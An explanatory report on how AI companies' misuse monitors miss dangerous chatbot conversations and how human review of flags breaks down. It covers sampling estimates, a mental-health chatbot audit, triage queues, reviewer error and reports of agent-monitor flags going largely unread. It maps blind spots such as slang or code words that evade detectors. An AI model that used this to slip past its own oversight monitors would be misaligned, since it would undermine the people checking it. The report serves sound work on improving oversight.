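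The Future Society/IEEE's *Model Protocol of Electronically Stored Information (ESI)* (2023) recommends reading 6,000 of the documents that search terms exclude. If none were relevant, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.05%, or 5,000 missed cases a day at the invented company. According to the guidelines, when relevant documents are extremely rare, even the largest manageable sample may be too small, and other evidence is needed.

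### Sampling near the threshold

A company can use its reviewers' time better by sampling more heavily where misses are likely. Suppose 20,000 of the 10 million conversations scored just below the monitor's threshold. Reviewers read 5,000 of these and find one dangerous conversation. They also read 3,000 of the other unflagged conversations and find none.

Each conversation that reviewers read from the band near the threshold represents four in that band, so the one dangerous conversation they found there gives an estimate of four missed cases. Without this reweighting, one dangerous conversation in 8,000 would suggest about 1,250 misses across the day's traffic.

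The estimate of four covers only the 20,000 conversations in the band. For the other 10 million or so, the limit is still about 10,000. The method works well if the monitor gives most dangerous conversations a fairly high score, even when it doesn't flag them, but it misses any that score too low to fall in the band. If the warehouse worker wrote about his rifle in slang that was missing from the monitor's training data, his conversation could score as low as a request for a recipe.

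### Comparing two detectors

Capture-recapture can estimate how many cases two detectors both missed. Biologists use it to count fish. They mark the fish in one catch, release them and see how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. For two detectors, A and B, the formula is:

estimated total = (cases A found × cases B found) / cases both found

Suppose detector A finds 80 dangerous conversations and detector B finds 50, including 40 that A also found. B found half of A's cases. If it also found half of all dangerous conversations, there would be 100 in total. Together the detectors found 90 different conversations, which would leave 10 that neither found.

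This calculation requires reviewers to confirm that the flagged cases are dangerous. Both detectors must also search the same traffic for the same kind of danger. The hardest condition to meet is independence, meaning that B is no more likely to find a case that A found than one that A missed.

Detectors with the same blind spots make the estimate too low. Suppose another 100 dangerous users write in code words that neither detector recognises. The detectors still find 80 and 50 cases, with 40 in common, so the formula still gives a total of 100. The true total is 200, so A's sensitivity is 40% instead of the estimated 80%. Two classifiers trained on similar examples could easily have this problem. Detectors that work in different ways, such as Anthropic's probe and a separate classifier, should share fewer blind spots, but their overlap can't reveal cases that neither can detect.

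If the detectors look for different things, the estimate can be far too high. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) searched 1.5 million messages to 25 chatbots for hostility and pressure toward the chatbot. A list of word patterns for insults, threats, jailbreaks and similar behaviour flagged 31,755 messages. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 16,484 for harassment or hate. Only 3,240 messages were flagged by both.

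Zeng and colleagues did not use capture-recapture, but applying its formula to their counts gives an estimate of about 162,000 messages, or 10.8% of the total. After checking samples of the flagged messages, they estimated that only 0.90% of all messages, about 13,500, were flagged and did contain mistreatment of the chatbot.

Much of the difference comes from false flags. Only 8.1% of the messages flagged only by the moderation classifier were aimed at the chatbot. If the formula uses only the estimated true flags, the total falls from 162,000 to about 24,000. That still suggests both detectors missed more than 10,000 cases, but this number is also unreliable, because the small overlap between the detectors partly reflects the different kinds of messages they catch. The word list catches attempts to override a chatbot's instructions, which may contain nothing toxic, while the classifier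 catches requests for racist jokes that insult nobody in the conversation.

Zeng and colleagues also examined 29 messages that neither detector had flagged. Four of them (13.8%, 95% interval 5.5% to 30.6%) were mistreatment under a broad definition. This small sample gave direct evidence that both detectors missed some cases, which the overlap between their flags could not provide.

### The audit of 20,000 conversations

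The published study closest to a full audit concerns users at risk of harming themselves. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) examined 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. Four of the six authors work for the company, and a fifth received research funding from it.

Ash has two safeguards against suicide and self-injury. The chatbot is trained to recognise the risk and suggest a crisis line. A separate classifier also scans the user's messages and can display a banner with crisis resources. The audit counted a failure when neither safeguard gave crisis resources to a user at risk.

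The team randomly selected 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December. A language model checked each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-injury. In September, one positive result was enough to flag a conversation. This produced more false flags than the clinicians could keep reviewing, so in December the team required three positive results.

Clinicians reviewed only the flagged conversations that Ash's own classifier had not already caught. Two psychologists read each one, and a third settled disagreements.

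| | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the sample | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Already caught by Ash's classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Sent to clinicians | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Risk confirmed by clinicians | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| No crisis resources given | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The classifier had missed all 80 conversations in which clinicians confirmed a risk, but the chatbot gave crisis resources in 77 of them. One user, for example, had explained a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier didn't flag the messages, but the chatbot interpreted them correctly and offered help.

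All three failures involved self-injury without suicidal intent. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous "SH" at the end of the session. In another, the chatbot got the user to promise to contact someone but gave no crisis line until two sessions later. In the third, the chatbot calmed a user who wanted to self-harm but didn't offer crisis resources, though the user had received them a week earlier and received them again three days later.

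Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 3 in 800, or 0.38%. The 800 include 264 conversations in which clinicians found no risk and 456 that the classifier flagged but clinicians never read. The paper's methods section defines the rate differently, as the share of clinician-confirmed risk conversations that received no crisis resources. That definition gives 3 in 80, or 3.75%, which is probably too high as an overall rate because the classifier had missed all 80. If all 456 flagged conversations involved genuine risk, the rate would be 3 in 536, or 0.56%.

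The team also took a random sample of 600 from the 20,000 conversations. Clinicians read all 600 without knowing what the judge or classifier had found. They confirmed a risk in six, and the chatbot had given crisis resources in each of those six. The judge had flagged them all, plus five harmless conversations.

The judge found all six cases, a measured sensitivity of 100%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 54.1% to 100%. The sample also suggests that about 200 of the 20,000 conversations involved a risk. With three known failures, the failure rate would be about 1.5%, higher than the published 0.38%, though an estimate based on six cases is rough.

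If a sample of 600 conversations contains no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.5% on the failure rate across all conversations. That would be 100 failures in 20,000 conversations, or half of the estimated 200 that involved a risk. The six confirmed cases alone give almost the same limit, because finding no failures in six cases is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 46%.

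Stamatis and colleagues give a much narrower estimate of 3 to 5.5 failures in the 20,000 conversations. They divide the three known failures by the judge's sensitivity, using 100% for the low estimate and 54.1% for the high one. This assumes the judge finds risky conversations that Ash mishandled as reliably as it finds other risky ones. But the judge and Ash are both language models, so wording that causes one to miss a risk may have the same effect on the other, just as both methods in capture-recapture may miss the same cases.

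In the September batch, the judge also flagged 318 conversations in only one or two of its four readings, too few to count as flagged under the December rule. None was a confirmed failure, which puts an upper bound of 0.94% on the failure rate in that group. This check doesn't cover the 9,424 September conversations that the judge never flagged.

The audit included only users who had agreed to share their data for research, and the team acknowledges that these users may differ from others. This problem would be worse for misuse monitoring because someone planning an attack has a reason to refuse to share data. Dangerous cases would also be much rarer. About 1% of the Ash conversations involved a risk, so a sample of 600 contained six. If one conversation in 100,000 were dangerous, finding six would take a sample of about 600,000.

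### Looking back from known attacks

Another way to estimate sensitivity is to start with people who have carried out attacks, find their chatbot accounts and check whether the monitor flagged them beforehand. If it had flagged 12 out of 20 attackers, the estimate would be 60%, with a 95% interval from 36% to 81%. This takes far less reading than a random audit, but the company must have kept the old conversations or a record of its flags.

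A list of attackers leaves out people who were stopped in time. Suppose 100 users plan attacks, the monitor flags 80 of them, and the police stop 60 of those. Of the 40 people who go on to attack, the monitor flagged only 20. Sensitivity calculated from the attackers alone would be 50% instead of 80%. The method can also overestimate sensitivity if the monitor misses an attacker's account under a false name and investigators never find it.

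In several recent cases, OpenAI is known to have looked at an attacker's account only after the attack. On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. A student is charged with the murders and has pleaded not guilty. According to Mother Jones' *Inside a mass shooter's harrowing history with ChatGPT* (2026), the student had sent ChatGPT more than 6,600 messages over the previous year. A month before the shooting, he described crashing a Hummer into a petrol pump, and on the morning of the shooting he asked 11 questions about mass shootings. He also asked when the student union was busiest.

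WLRN's *Alleged FSU shooter consulted ChatGPT on when to attack* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it identified the account after learning of the shooting in late April. OpenAI didn't answer questions about how its reporting system worked, and Mother Jones adds that the company hasn't said whether its automated system ever flagged the account. The monitor may have missed the conversations, or flagged them and nobody responded. OpenAI could settle this by releasing the account's flag history.

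The record is just as incomplete for the man who used ChatGPT to plan an attack and blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas on 1 January 2025. SFist's *ChatGPT Has Now Been Used In Two High-Profile, Violent Attacks* (2026) reports that no OpenAI employee checked his logs until afterwards. It suggests that OpenAI may have started flagging such questions only after this attack. If so, his conversations were missed cases because no monitor covered them. OpenAI also discovered the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account only after the shooting.

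Even if OpenAI confirmed that its monitor had missed all three accounts, this would show only that misses occur. Three misses would mean a sensitivity of 25% if there had been four dangerous users in total, and 99.9% if there had been 3,000. News reports can't provide that total, because journalists learn about the people who attacked and rarely about those who gave up or were stopped. A company that plants made-up cases in its own traffic knows the total, but those cases may be easier to detect than real ones.

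## From flag to reviewer: triage, queues and delay

When the monitor flags the warehouse worker on Tuesday night, nobody at the company knows about him yet. Software first has to record the flag and send it on. An AI filter may check the conversation again and close the flag if it looks harmless. Another model may summarise the conversation so that a reviewer doesn't have to read all five evenings. The company also has to rank the flag against the others waiting and assign it to someone. This sorting, called triage, determines which flags people review first, or at all. A true flag can be lost at any of these steps without anyone deciding to ignore it.

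### Flags that never reach a reviewer

Sometimes the software fails to pass a flag on to reviewers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting, meant only for internal use, that stopped Anthropic's classifiers from blocking dangerous biological content in chats with contractors. It also turned off logging, so flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". Reviewers could hardly have noticed, because their queue would have looked the same if there had been less to flag.

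Anthropic later had its model Claude Sonnet 5 scan every message people sent during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job at one of its vendors. A company could catch this kind of failure early by comparing how many flags its classifiers raise each day with how many reach the queue.

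AI filters also discard some true flags. At the invented company, for example, the second stage closes about 10 true flags a day before any reviewer sees them.

Anthropic used a similar two-stage filter in 2026 to search its internal transcripts for security incidents involving its own models. The first stage scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million of them (1.9%) to Claude to review. The scan found all four incidents Anthropic already knew about. This is weak evidence that the filter works, because with only four cases the 95% interval for its sensitivity is 40% to 100%.

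An earlier search had missed one of the four incidents, which dated from January, because it left out the relevant transcripts. Anthropic noticed those transcripts in August, while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

If a flag gets through the filter, a poor summary can still hide the danger. A model might describe the warehouse worker's five evenings as "user is upset about losing his job and is thinking of confronting his supervisor". This is accurate but leaves out the rifle and Friday, so a reviewer would have no reason to hurry or to open the full conversation. The risk is greater when a model summarises many conversations and then summarises the summaries, because the final summary can't include a detail that the earlier ones left out.

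### How many flags people read

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reports that Anthropic's AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and that people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. AI filters and summaries determine which transcripts people read. At OpenAI, between 0.001% and 0.01% of trajectories, which are records of the steps an AI agent takes, went to further review.

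Pistillo and colleagues took these numbers from the companies' own publications. Anthropic's numbers come from its August 2026 risk report and an article on measuring the pace of AI development. OpenAI's come from a March 2026 article about monitoring its coding agents. Pistillo and colleagues say that article implies the range.

Both sets of figures are about AI agents that the companies use internally to write code and do research. The monitors look for misbehaving agents, not customers planning attacks, so the figures don't show what share of flags on ChatGPT or Claude users goes unread. Some flags on customers do reach people. About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed whether to tell the police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker's conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*.

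The Anthropic and OpenAI figures also can't be compared directly, because Anthropic's 50 in 100,000 is a share of flags and OpenAI's percentage is a share of all trajectories. Anthropic's monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, so its agents must produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people read between 0.00005% and 0.0001%. OpenAI sends at least ten times as large a share of its trajectories to review. Anthropic's figures cover only its most-used internal platform.

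AI filters checked the other 99,950 flags, so Anthropic did not ignore them. If nearly all were false alarms, reading them would have wasted the reviewers' time. These figures don't show how many flags of real misuse the filters closed, which is the important number.

Reviewers could estimate the share of closed flags that were serious by reading a random sample of them. If they read 3,000 and found nothing serious, the rule of three would put the upper limit on that share at 0.1%, or about 100 serious flags closed each week. At the current pace of 50 transcripts a week, reading that sample would take 60 weeks. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that it "did not run extensive evaluations of the recursive summarization and human review steps". They add that OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

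Anthropic says these reviews almost always happen within a week of the transcript, and within a few days during early deployments. If a company reviewed customers' conversations at the same speed, a review that took the full week would come too late for the warehouse worker, who plans to act three days after his conversation is flagged.

Pistillo and colleagues also warn that a sudden incident could overwhelm the reviewers. In their example, an incident produces 5,000 flags and people can read about 50 transcripts a week, so clearing the backlog would take 100 weeks. But the example counts flags before filtering and reviews after it. Anthropic's monitors already raise 20 times as many flags in a normal week, and at the usual ratio of flags to reviews, another 5,000 would add only two or three reviews. The backlog would arise if the filters passed most of the 5,000 to reviewers, as they should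 if the flags were genuine. Pistillo and colleagues accept that a company could speed up its reviews in an emergency, but they doubt this would be enough in a severe one.

### When alerts arrive faster than people can read them

The invented company sends its reviewers 285 alerts a day, of which about 85 are true and 200 false. If it has 12 reviewers who work every day and each read 19 alerts a day, spending about 25 minutes on each, they read 228 alerts and leave 57 unread every day.

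If they always open the oldest alert first, they eventually read everything, but the wait keeps growing. After t days:

backlog = (285 − 228) × t = 57t

wait for a new alert = 57t / 228 = t/4 days

After 30 days, the backlog is 1,710 alerts and a new alert waits about 7.5 days. The warehouse worker's alert has to be read within about three days, and the wait is already too long for that after 12 days.

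If the reviewers open the newest alert first, they read 80% of alerts within a day. They never get to the other 57, because each new day brings more alerts than they can read. About 17 of those 57 are true.

The time of day can determine which alerts reviewers never read. Suppose alerts arrive evenly around the clock and all 12 reviewers work from nine to five. Each morning they start with the latest alerts and work backwards through the night, while opening new ones as they come in. By five o'clock they have worked back to about ten the previous evening. They never reach the alerts that arrived between five and ten, which may well be when the warehouse worker writes his messages.

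Over 30 days, the team reads 6,840 of 8,550 alerts whether it starts with the newest or the oldest, so a company that published only the share of alerts read would report 80% either way. But by day 30, a team that starts with the newest still reads 80% of new alerts in time to prevent an attack planned for three days after the alert, while a team that starts with the oldest reads none in time.

Hiring enough reviewers to match the daily number of alerts doesn't remove an existing backlog. With three more people, the team could keep up with the 285 alerts that arrive each day and the backlog would stop growing, but a new alert would still wait six days behind the 1,710 already there. Hiring six people instead of three would let the team read 342 a day and clear the backlog in 30 days.

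A team that normally keeps up can also fall behind after a surge. Suppose the invented company's reviewers can read 300 alerts a day, and a news event, like the one that set off Anthropic's nuclear classifier, doubles its alerts to 570 a day for three days. The reviewers fall 810 alerts behind. Once alerts return to 285 a day, they can clear only 15 of the backlog each day, so they need another 54 days to catch up.

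Automatic responses can limit the damage while an alert waits for review. Business Standard reports that when ChatGPT flags an attempt to find or generate child sexual abuse material, it now removes the conversation and pauses the user's access for 24 hours. That pause would cover a one-day wait, but with a 7.5-day queue it would end long before a reviewer reached the alert.

### Ranking alerts by severity

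Reviewers can start with the alerts that have the highest danger scores instead of going by age. The table shows how this might work at the invented company if its scores were fairly good.

| Danger score | Alerts a day | True alerts | Alerts read | True alerts read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 95 | 55 | 95 | 55 |
| Medium | 110 | 22 | 110 | 22 |
| Low | 80 | 8 | 23 | about 2 |
| Total | 285 | 85 | 228 | about 79 |

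The same 12 reviewers now read about 79 true alerts a day, compared with 68 when they opened the newest first. But the six true alerts they miss all have low scores. When reviewers went by age, a low-scoring true alert that arrived at a typical time had the same 80% chance of being read as any other. Now only 23 of the 80 low-scoring alerts get read, or 29%. The lowest-scoring alerts are never read, because enough higher-scoring ones arrive every day to fill the reviewers' time. If the warehouse worker wrote about his rifle in slang and his message only just reached the monitor's threshold, no one would read his alert.

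Under strict ranking, reviewers also never find out which of the lowest-scoring alerts were true. The company could instead have them read the top 200 alerts and pick the other 28 at random from the remaining 85, giving each of those 85 a one-in-three chance of being opened. With the numbers in the table, reviewers would still read about 79 true alerts a day, and the random picks would show how many true alerts the ranking puts near the bottom.

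The order also depends on what the score measures. Suppose one alert has a 90% chance of being a spam operation and another has a 10% chance of being a planned shooting. Ranking by likelihood puts the spam first, while multiplying likelihood by potential harm puts the shooting first. Neither ranking accounts for time. If the possible attacker has named Friday, that alert should move up the queue as Friday approaches, while an alert about someone with no date in mind can wait another day at less risk.

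### Who gets the alert

A high-ranking alert can still go to the wrong person. Because the warehouse worker asked about unlocked doors, his case might go to a team that deals with theft, which would then have to notice the threat and pass it on. The alert might also go to someone who is on leave or can't read the user's language. If a business customer reviews its own alerts, those alerts could go to an employee who left the month before.

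Grow Therapy, an American company that connects patients with therapists, sends urgent alerts from its AI coaching tool to the patient's own therapist. Patients use the tool between sessions, and a separate language model checks each message for signs of danger (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, 2026). If it detects a serious risk, such as active suicidal thoughts, the software pauses the conversation, displays a crisis line and notifies the therapist, who decides whether to restore access.

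The therapist knows far more about the patient than a hired reviewer would, but may be asleep or on holiday when the alert arrives. The pause and the crisis line don't depend on the therapist seeing the alert. A company looking for planned attacks has no such person to notify, since it usually knows its users only through their accounts and conversations.

### Evidence that triage helps

Grow Therapy also uses triage to check the quality of its coaching. A language model scores every conversation for qualities such as empathy, safety and effectiveness, and clinicians review a selection. They prioritize conversations with safety events and sample low-scoring and unusually long conversations more heavily. They also read a random sample of unflagged conversations for comparison.

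The company applied its system to 352,649 conversations over about ten months. Clinicians judged flagged conversations to be lower quality at about four times the rate of unflagged ones, according to Scult and colleagues. If both kinds take equally long to read, a reviewer would find about four times as many lower-quality conversations in an hour of reading flagged ones as in an hour of reading unflagged ones.

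Scult and colleagues don't give the underlying rates, which makes the result hard to interpret. Clinicians might have confirmed problems in 80% of flagged conversations and 20% of unflagged ones, or in 4% and 1%. In the first case, many poor conversations would go unflagged. Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, a fourth advises it and the fifth is collaborating with it on other research.

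The study measured the quality of coaching, and a factor of four would be far too small for finding rare misuse. If one conversation in 100,000 were dangerous, and flagged conversations were four times as likely to be dangerous as unflagged ones, at most four in 100,000 flagged conversations would be dangerous. Reviewers would have to read at least 25,000 of them, on average, to find one. At the invented company, 30% of alerts are true, so a flagged conversation is about 200,000 times as likely to be dangerous as an unflagged one.

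The clinicians were less likely to find a problem in a low-scoring conversation if the safety system had already intervened, often by steering the conversation towards something more suitable for the patient. For coaching, this could justify giving such conversations a lower priority. Doing the same for misuse would be risky, because a user the chatbot has refused to help may still be planning an attack.

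Human review can also reduce false alerts. Grow Therapy's clinicians noticed that the safety system was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources unnecessarily, so the company adjusted the thresholds. Scult and colleagues say later checks found fewer unnecessary interruptions and no drop in the detection of genuine risk, but they don't say how large the improvement was.

OpenAI estimates that its image classifier for child sexual abuse material reduced the number of images for review by 48% while finding roughly as much of the material, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). The estimate comes from the company's own evaluation on images that users had uploaded.

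At the invented company, a reduction of that size would lower the daily number of alerts from 285 to 148 and keep the 85 true ones. Eight reviewers could read them all, and the current 12 would also have time to check a random sample of what the monitor had left out. The estimate may not apply to conversations, though, because a reviewer can usually see abuse in an image but may need to read messages from several days to recognize a threat.

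The two tools could also find the same number of abusive images but not the same ones. If each found 100 and only 90 overlapped, switching to the new tool would gain 10 cases and lose 10 that the old one caught. OpenAI could check this by running both tools on the same uploads and having reviewers look at the images that only one of them flagged.

The classifier gives each image a risk score that reviewers can use to decide what to open first. At fal, an early tester, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, according to Newsroom America. Another early user, invideo AI, said one in four flagged cases led to a ban. The fal result supports reviewing high-confidence flags first, but it doesn't show how many of the lower-confidence flags, which reviewers would reach last, were correct.

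## Why reviewers overlook or dismiss true alerts

Suppose a reviewer opens the alert about the warehouse worker on Wednesday morning, two days before he plans to bring his rifle. She may still skim past the message about Friday, or she may read it, decide he is only venting and close the alert.

The reviewer is a second detector who, like the monitor, catches some of the dangerous cases and has a threshold for treating a case as serious. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, distinguishes between that threshold and her ability to tell dangerous cases from harmless ones.

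### Poor judgment or a high bar

The theory assumes that each alert leaves the reviewer with an impression of danger, which it treats as a number. Dangerous conversations score higher on average, but the two groups overlap because some threats sound like jokes and some jokes sound like threats. The reviewer escalates an alert, meaning she passes it on as serious, when the number exceeds her own bar. Two formulas describe her:

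d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of true alerts she escalates, and F is the share of false alerts she escalates. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The value d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the average dangerous and the average harmless conversation as she perceives them. If d′ is 0, she is guessing. The criterion, c, is her bar for escalating. A value of 0 is neutral, and a positive value means she is reluctant to escalate.

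Suppose two reviewers each judge the same 100 true and 100 false alerts.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts escalated | 70 | 70 |
| False alerts escalated | 30 | 2 |
| d′ | 1.05 | 2.58 |
| c | 0 | 0.76 |
| False alerts escalated if the reviewer lowers the bar to catch 90 true ones | 59 | 10 |

Reviewers A and B both dismiss 30 true alerts, but for different reasons. Reviewer B is good at telling true alerts from false ones but requires too much evidence before she escalates. Instructing her to escalate more readily would lead her to escalate 20 more true alerts and 8 more false ones. Reviewer A is worse at telling them apart, so the same instruction would make him escalate more than half of the false alerts. He needs more context, better training or more time per case.

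A company can calculate d′ and c only from alerts whose true status it knows, and it can't take that status from the reviewers' own verdicts. The same problem affects the precision figures discussed earlier. At the invented company, 85 of 285 daily alerts are true, a precision of 30%. If every reviewer there judged like Reviewer B, they would escalate about 64 of the alerts, and if the company trusted their verdicts, it would put its monitor's precision at 22%. Its engineers might then raise the monitor's threshold, even though the reviewers caused the apparent drop in precision.

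### Too many false alarms

Designers of alarm systems usually set thresholds low to miss as few critical events as possible, according to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*. Most alarms are then false, and people may start to respond slowly or not at all, which psychologists call the "cry wolf" effect.

The researcher Joachim Meyer distinguishes two ways of trusting an alarm. Compliance means acting when it sounds, and reliance means carrying on while it is silent. People who review chatbot alerts have little choice about reliance, because they never see the conversations the monitor didn't flag. But false alarms can still make them less likely to act on the alerts they receive.

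Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested both kinds of trust on 32 students. Each student used a joystick to track a drifting target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The student had to press a key whenever the gauge left its safe range, a failure that occurred in 40 of the 80 test trials. One group had no alarm, one had a perfect alarm, one had an alarm that also sounded falsely 32 times, and one had an alarm that missed 32 of the 40 failures.

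| Alarm | Response time when a true alarm sounded | d′ | True alarms accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 seconds (same trials, no alarm) | 3.03 | – |
| Perfect | 0.41 seconds | 3.20 | 96% |
| With 32 false alarms | 1.69 seconds | 2.04 | 93% |
| With 32 missed failures | 0.37 seconds | 2.61 | 100% |

In this experiment, frequent false alarms delayed and confused the students more than they led them to dismiss alarms. The students took four times as long to respond as with a perfect alarm, probably because they checked the gauge before pressing the key. They also judged less accurately than students who had no alarm. But they still accepted 93% of the true alarms, and their criterion didn't differ reliably from that of the other groups.

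An extra second hardly matters when a reviewer is reading about an attack planned for later that week. An experiment with 80 trials can't show whether months of false alerts would lead her to dismiss a true one. The students also learned after every trial whether they had been right, which reviewers of threats seldom do.

Evidence from real workplaces is mixed. In air traffic control, software warns controllers when two aircraft are about to come too close. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks around 497 of these warnings at five facilities and found that 47% were false. Controllers at facilities with more false warnings did not ignore more true ones or respond to them more slowly.

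The controllers had the advantage of already watching the aircraft, and they often acted before the warning came. A chatbot reviewer usually first learns of a conversation when the monitor flags it, so she has no earlier impression to weigh against her distrust of the monitor. These facilities also had a lower false-alarm rate than the invented company's 70%.

Other estimates for air traffic control are higher. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of en-route conflict warnings and 91% of warnings that an aircraft was flying too low were nuisance alerts. They based these estimates partly on how many alerts controllers responded to, so a true warning that a controller wrongly ignored could be counted as a nuisance. Wrongly dismissing a true alert lowers the measured precision of a misuse monitor in the same way.

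Studies of drivers have also had mixed results. In *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, drivers who had received a false warning were slower to move over at the next true one, but two false warnings had no more effect than one. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026) cites simulator studies in which more false alarms lowered compliance and others in which compliance stayed about the same. It also cites one in which false alarms helped, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system coped better when it missed a hazard.

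Evidence from hospitals suggests that frequent alarms can lead staff to ignore important ones. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, covers 48 studies of alerts from devices that patients wear. The effects were mainly negative in 30 studies, positive in 14 and mixed in 4, though these counts don't show how large the effects were. Nurses and doctors ignored some alarms, including ones that could have meant a patient was getting worse, and staff sometimes switched the alarms off. The review links this to alarm fatigue, in which people become less responsive after frequent alarms that require no action.

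A nurse's alarm interrupts her while she is caring for someone else. Interruption should matter less to a reviewer at an AI company, because opening alerts is her main job. Reading 19 alerts a day, of which 13 or 14 turn out to be harmless, could still teach the reviewer to expect every alert to be harmless.

### Rare threats

People also miss rare things when no alarm is involved. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people searched for a target that was present in either half of the trials or 1% of them. They missed 7% of targets when targets were common and 30% when they were rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. It also occurs in trained radiologists and airport screeners, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026).

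When targets are rare, people mainly become more reluctant to report them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched for the same kind of target at a medium and a low frequency. When targets were rare, the criterion, which reflects how much evidence people need before reporting a target, rose by 1.80 standard deviations on average, a very large effect. The change in d′, which measures how well people distinguish targets from non-targets, was small (0.13) and could have been due to chance. Rarity thus tends to make people behave like Reviewer B, who can recognise a threat but hesitates to report it.

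The true shift is probably smaller than 1.80. The smallest studies reported the largest effects, which often means that small studies with weak results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria, because those comparisons lacked the necessary data.

A higher bar for rare threats is not necessarily a mistake. If the reviewer's impressions follow the bell curves described above, the criterion that minimises the total cost of her errors is:

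best c = ln[(false alerts / true alerts) × (cost of a false escalation / cost of a missed case)] / d′

A reviewer with a d′ of 2.58 might consider a missed case ten times as bad as a false escalation. If she sees 85 true and 200 false alerts a day, her best criterion is −0.56 and she catches 97% of the true ones. If only 9 alerts are true and 200 are false, her best criterion rises to 0.31 and she catches 84%, even though her ability and priorities haven't changed. To keep catching 97% when true alerts become rarer, she would have to accept many more false escalations for each true one.

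The frequency that matters is the share of dangerous cases among the conversations the reviewer reads. At the invented company, dangerous cases make up one in 100,000 conversations overall but 30% of alerts, so the filters that shorten her queue may also keep her more attentive. In most of the low-frequency conditions that Caruso and colleagues analysed, targets appeared in 2% to 5% of trials, which is closer to a company where 9 of 209 alerts are true.

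Reviewers who audit random unflagged conversations face far worse odds, so they may well pass over a dangerous case when one finally comes.

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items one at a time along a continuous scale. When people got no feedback, they broadened a category as it became rare, including items they would earlier have left out, but they became stricter when they did get feedback. When the task was to tell cancer cells from healthy white blood cells, rarity made both novices and experts stricter if they received feedback, but made no reliable difference if they didn't.

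Reviewing a conversation involves both search and judgment. The reviewer has to find the sentence about a rifle among five evenings of complaints, then judge whether it is serious enough to count as a threat, and she may never learn whether she was right. Laboratory results therefore don't show whether the rarity of real threats would make her dismiss too many alerts or escalate too many.

Reviewers may miss some true alerts because their attention lapses, not because of their threshold for escalating an alert. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets present in 10% or 50% of trials, and they attribute most of the missed rare targets to lapses of attention. If the same is true of reviewers, shorter sessions could help more than telling them to escalate more readily.

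### Trusting the machine when it sees no danger

A reviewer often sees an automated assessment alongside the conversation, such as a low danger score or a summary that mentions the user's lost job but leaves out their rifle. Automation bias is the tendency to give such assessments too much weight. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes apparent over-reliance on automation as a recognised cause of bad outcomes where computers support human decisions.

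People don't always assume that a silent alarm means nothing is wrong. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, students used an alarm that missed 32 of 40 failures. They accepted its silence in only 5% of those misses and caught nearly all the rest by watching the gauge themselves. But they also reported a failure in 18% of the trials in which the alarm was correctly silent.

These students had good reason to be suspicious of the alarm, because the researchers had told them which kind of error to expect and it failed often enough for them to notice. A misuse filter that labels conversations "low risk" may be right 99 times out of 100, and its mistakes usually stay hidden, so a reviewer would have much less reason to check its labels.

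A reviewer who defers to the monitor whenever she is unsure repeats its mistakes. Her review then adds least in the cases that most need a second opinion, such as a threat written in slang that the monitor scored just above its threshold.

### When reviewers disagree

The correct answer is unknown for most alerts, so companies may check whether reviewers agree instead. Simple agreement rates are misleading when few alerts are serious. Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 alerts and each escalate 20, with only 10 in common. They agree on 980 alerts, or 98%, but on only 10 of the 30 that at least one of them escalated.

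Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each reviewer escalated 2% of alerts at random, they would agree 96.08% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or 0.49, about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

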